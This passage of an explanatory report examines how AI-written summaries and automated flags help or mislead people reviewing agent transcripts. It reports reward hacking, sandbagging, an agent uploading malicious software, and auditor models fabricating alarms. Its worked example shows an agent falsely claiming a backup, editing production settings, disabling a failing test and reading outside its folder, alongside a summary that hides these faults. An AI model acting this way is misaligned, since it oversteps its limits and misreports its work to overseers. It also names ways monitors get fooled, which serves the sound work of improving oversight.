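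Fluent writing can make such errors harder to suspect. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated summaries by humans and five leading models without knowing who wrote which. They ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time, and found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source. But they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent. Coherence helps persuade jurors to accept a story and feel sure of it, so a reviewer may trust a summary more because it reads well.

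Liu and colleagues also found that the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did. In a transcript, the agent's own account makes the most sense in that order. If a summary included both a rule from step 1 and the breach of it at step 310, they would probably still be far apart. None of these studies used agent transcripts, so they show what summarisers tend to do but not how often they would do it with transcripts.

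### Long transcripts

Models can read a long transcript without getting tired, but they may still overlook parts of it. In 2026 tests, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Obvious attacks were hardest to detect in the middle of a transcript. Having the model check at several points helped, as did regular reminders of what to look for, although the reminders did little for subtle attacks.

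Length doesn't affect all models equally. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on artificial agent transcripts of two to 64 turns. Two lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as the transcripts grew, while the other five stayed level or improved slightly. Scores on short transcripts didn't predict which two would get worse. A 64-turn transcript is still far shorter than one of 800,000 tokens, so the other five could also lose accuracy on longer transcripts. An organisation should therefore test its own summariser on transcripts as long as the ones it will read.

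Using a second model to check the summary may not solve the problem. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) describes a method in which a model evaluates summaries and uses its evaluations to improve them. Above about 27,000 words, or roughly 36,000 tokens, the evaluations may become unreliable, and a mistaken evaluation can make the summary worse. The median coding transcript in one of the collections described earlier is about that long. The paper suggests splitting the text into sections, but the model could then miss a breach that depends on two distant steps, because they could be in different sections.

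### Automated flags and false alarms

An automated flag marks a run or a step as suspicious. Unlike a summary, it is one definite claim that a reviewer can check, and researchers can count how often such flags are wrong.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models on transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled for misconduct. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding what a model can do). All the models flagged one easy case, in which an agent changed the scoring program to pass every answer and explained this in its reasoning. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because researchers had told models to sabotage their tasks and then edited those instructions out of the reasoning. Real cases could be easier or harder to detect.

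A 5% error rate sounds low, but most runs are innocent. The share of flagged runs that really contain misconduct is:

(π × h) ÷ (π × h + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of runs that contain misconduct, h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. The table uses h = 80% and f = 5% for 10,000 runs.

| Runs with misconduct | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
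|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 500 | 2% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report that appears to describe the same study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. A 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% or 4% of runs contained misconduct.

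Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. In the bottom row of the table, a reviewer would dismiss about 60 false alarms for each real case. People tend to miss rare targets, so some reviewers would probably dismiss the real case too. A stricter threshold would spare them many false alarms but miss more misconduct.

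A transcript can mislead an AI monitor that flags suspicious actions, just as it can mislead an AI that writes summaries. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of its most serious hacking incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

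Removing the agent's words isn't always better, though. In another incident, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. It is safest to keep the agent's account but label it clearly as the agent's.

An AI reviewer can also be too suspicious. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to question other models and look for hidden faults. When they used simple rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms low. A company that rewards a summariser only for finding misconduct might run into the same problem.

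Flags and summaries fail in different ways, so reviewers can use one to check the other. A flag on step 140 would lead a reviewer to the production edit even if the summary described it as routine. A good summary could explain which rule the edit broke, which the flag would not. Neither helps when both miss the same act, which is more likely if the same model produced them.

### Two summaries of the database run

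An AI model might summarise the database run like this:

> The agent moved the customer database to the new system. It planned the work carefully, took a backup, copied the tables and updated the settings. It also resolved several minor problems, including an unreliable test that was blocking progress. All tests pass, and the migration is complete.

This reads well, and much of it is true. It also conceals every fault in the run.

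| Wording | What happened | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "took a backup" | The agent planned and reported a backup but never ran one | The model repeated the agent's claim as fact |
| "updated the settings" | The agent edited the production settings | Compression removed the decisive word |
| "an unreliable test" | The agent switched off a failing test that may have found a real fault | The model took the agent's side |
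| "All tests pass" | One test no longer ran | The claim lost its limits |
| Nothing about step 310 | The agent read a file outside the project folder | The model left the step out |

A better summary would go through the rules one at a time. The file names, test name and number of tests in this version are invented.

| Rule | What the agent said | What the record shows | Steps to open |
|---|---|---|---|
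| Back up before any change | "I took a backup" | Missing step: the plan lists a backup, but no backup command ran | 12, closing report |
| Do not change production settings | Nothing | Edited "settings-production.yaml"; the permitted file is "settings-test.yaml" | 1, 140 |
| Leave the tests in place | "All tests pass" | Switched off "test_refund_totals" after it failed; in the last run, 46 tests passed and one did not run | 260, last test run |
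| Read only inside the project folder | Nothing | Read "/shared/billing/notes.txt" | 1, 310 |

Below the table, the summary should state how the model looked for a backup, what it could not determine, and anything unusual that the four rules don't cover.

The two versions differ mainly in how easily a reviewer can check them. The first gives no reason to open the transcript and no indication of where to look, while the second lets a reviewer check the main accusations in a few minutes. Checking matters because the second version could also be wrong, and a mistake in a column headed "What the record shows" might be more convincing than the same mistake in a paragraph.

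Telling a model to be accurate probably won't be enough to produce the better version. Zyskind's results suggest that dividing the work is more reliable. The models judged each question and checked the cited papers separately, and a fixed template combined the results. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called a new question open from 8% to 95%. In a related test, asking the systems to state their judgement first raised the average only from 52% to 63%. For a transcript, one model could fill in the third column from the commands and outputs alone, and a separate check could compare each entry with the steps it cites. Nobody appears to have tried this on agent transcripts with human readers.

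### Which features researchers have tested on people

| Feature | Tests on people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links to evidence | Yes, with summaries of documents and with the work of a web agent | Faster and more accurate reading of documents; no clear gain in accuracy with the agent |
| Exact details | Indirectly, with spoken accounts of filmed missions | Better memory for details that the account repeated accurately than for ones it left vague |
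| Missing steps | Only as part of a checklist | Some participants valued it, but nobody measured its effect separately |
| Agent's claims kept apart from the record | None found | Removing the agent's reasoning helped an AI monitor in one incident |
| Separate checks combined in a template | None found | Clearer answers, but only AI models played the part of readers |

The links have the strongest evidence from people. Separating the agent's claims from the record has the best support from a real incident, but the reader in that incident was a monitor model. People might respond differently. They can be suspicious of an agent's reasoning in a way the monitor was not, or they might ignore the labels once the summary becomes familiar.

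Experiments on AI text and false memory don't settle whether a better summary would protect reviewers, because the clearest effect came from a misleading chatbot, not a written summary. It also isn't safe to judge a summary by whether reviewers like it, because a reviewer who has only the summary can't see what it left out.
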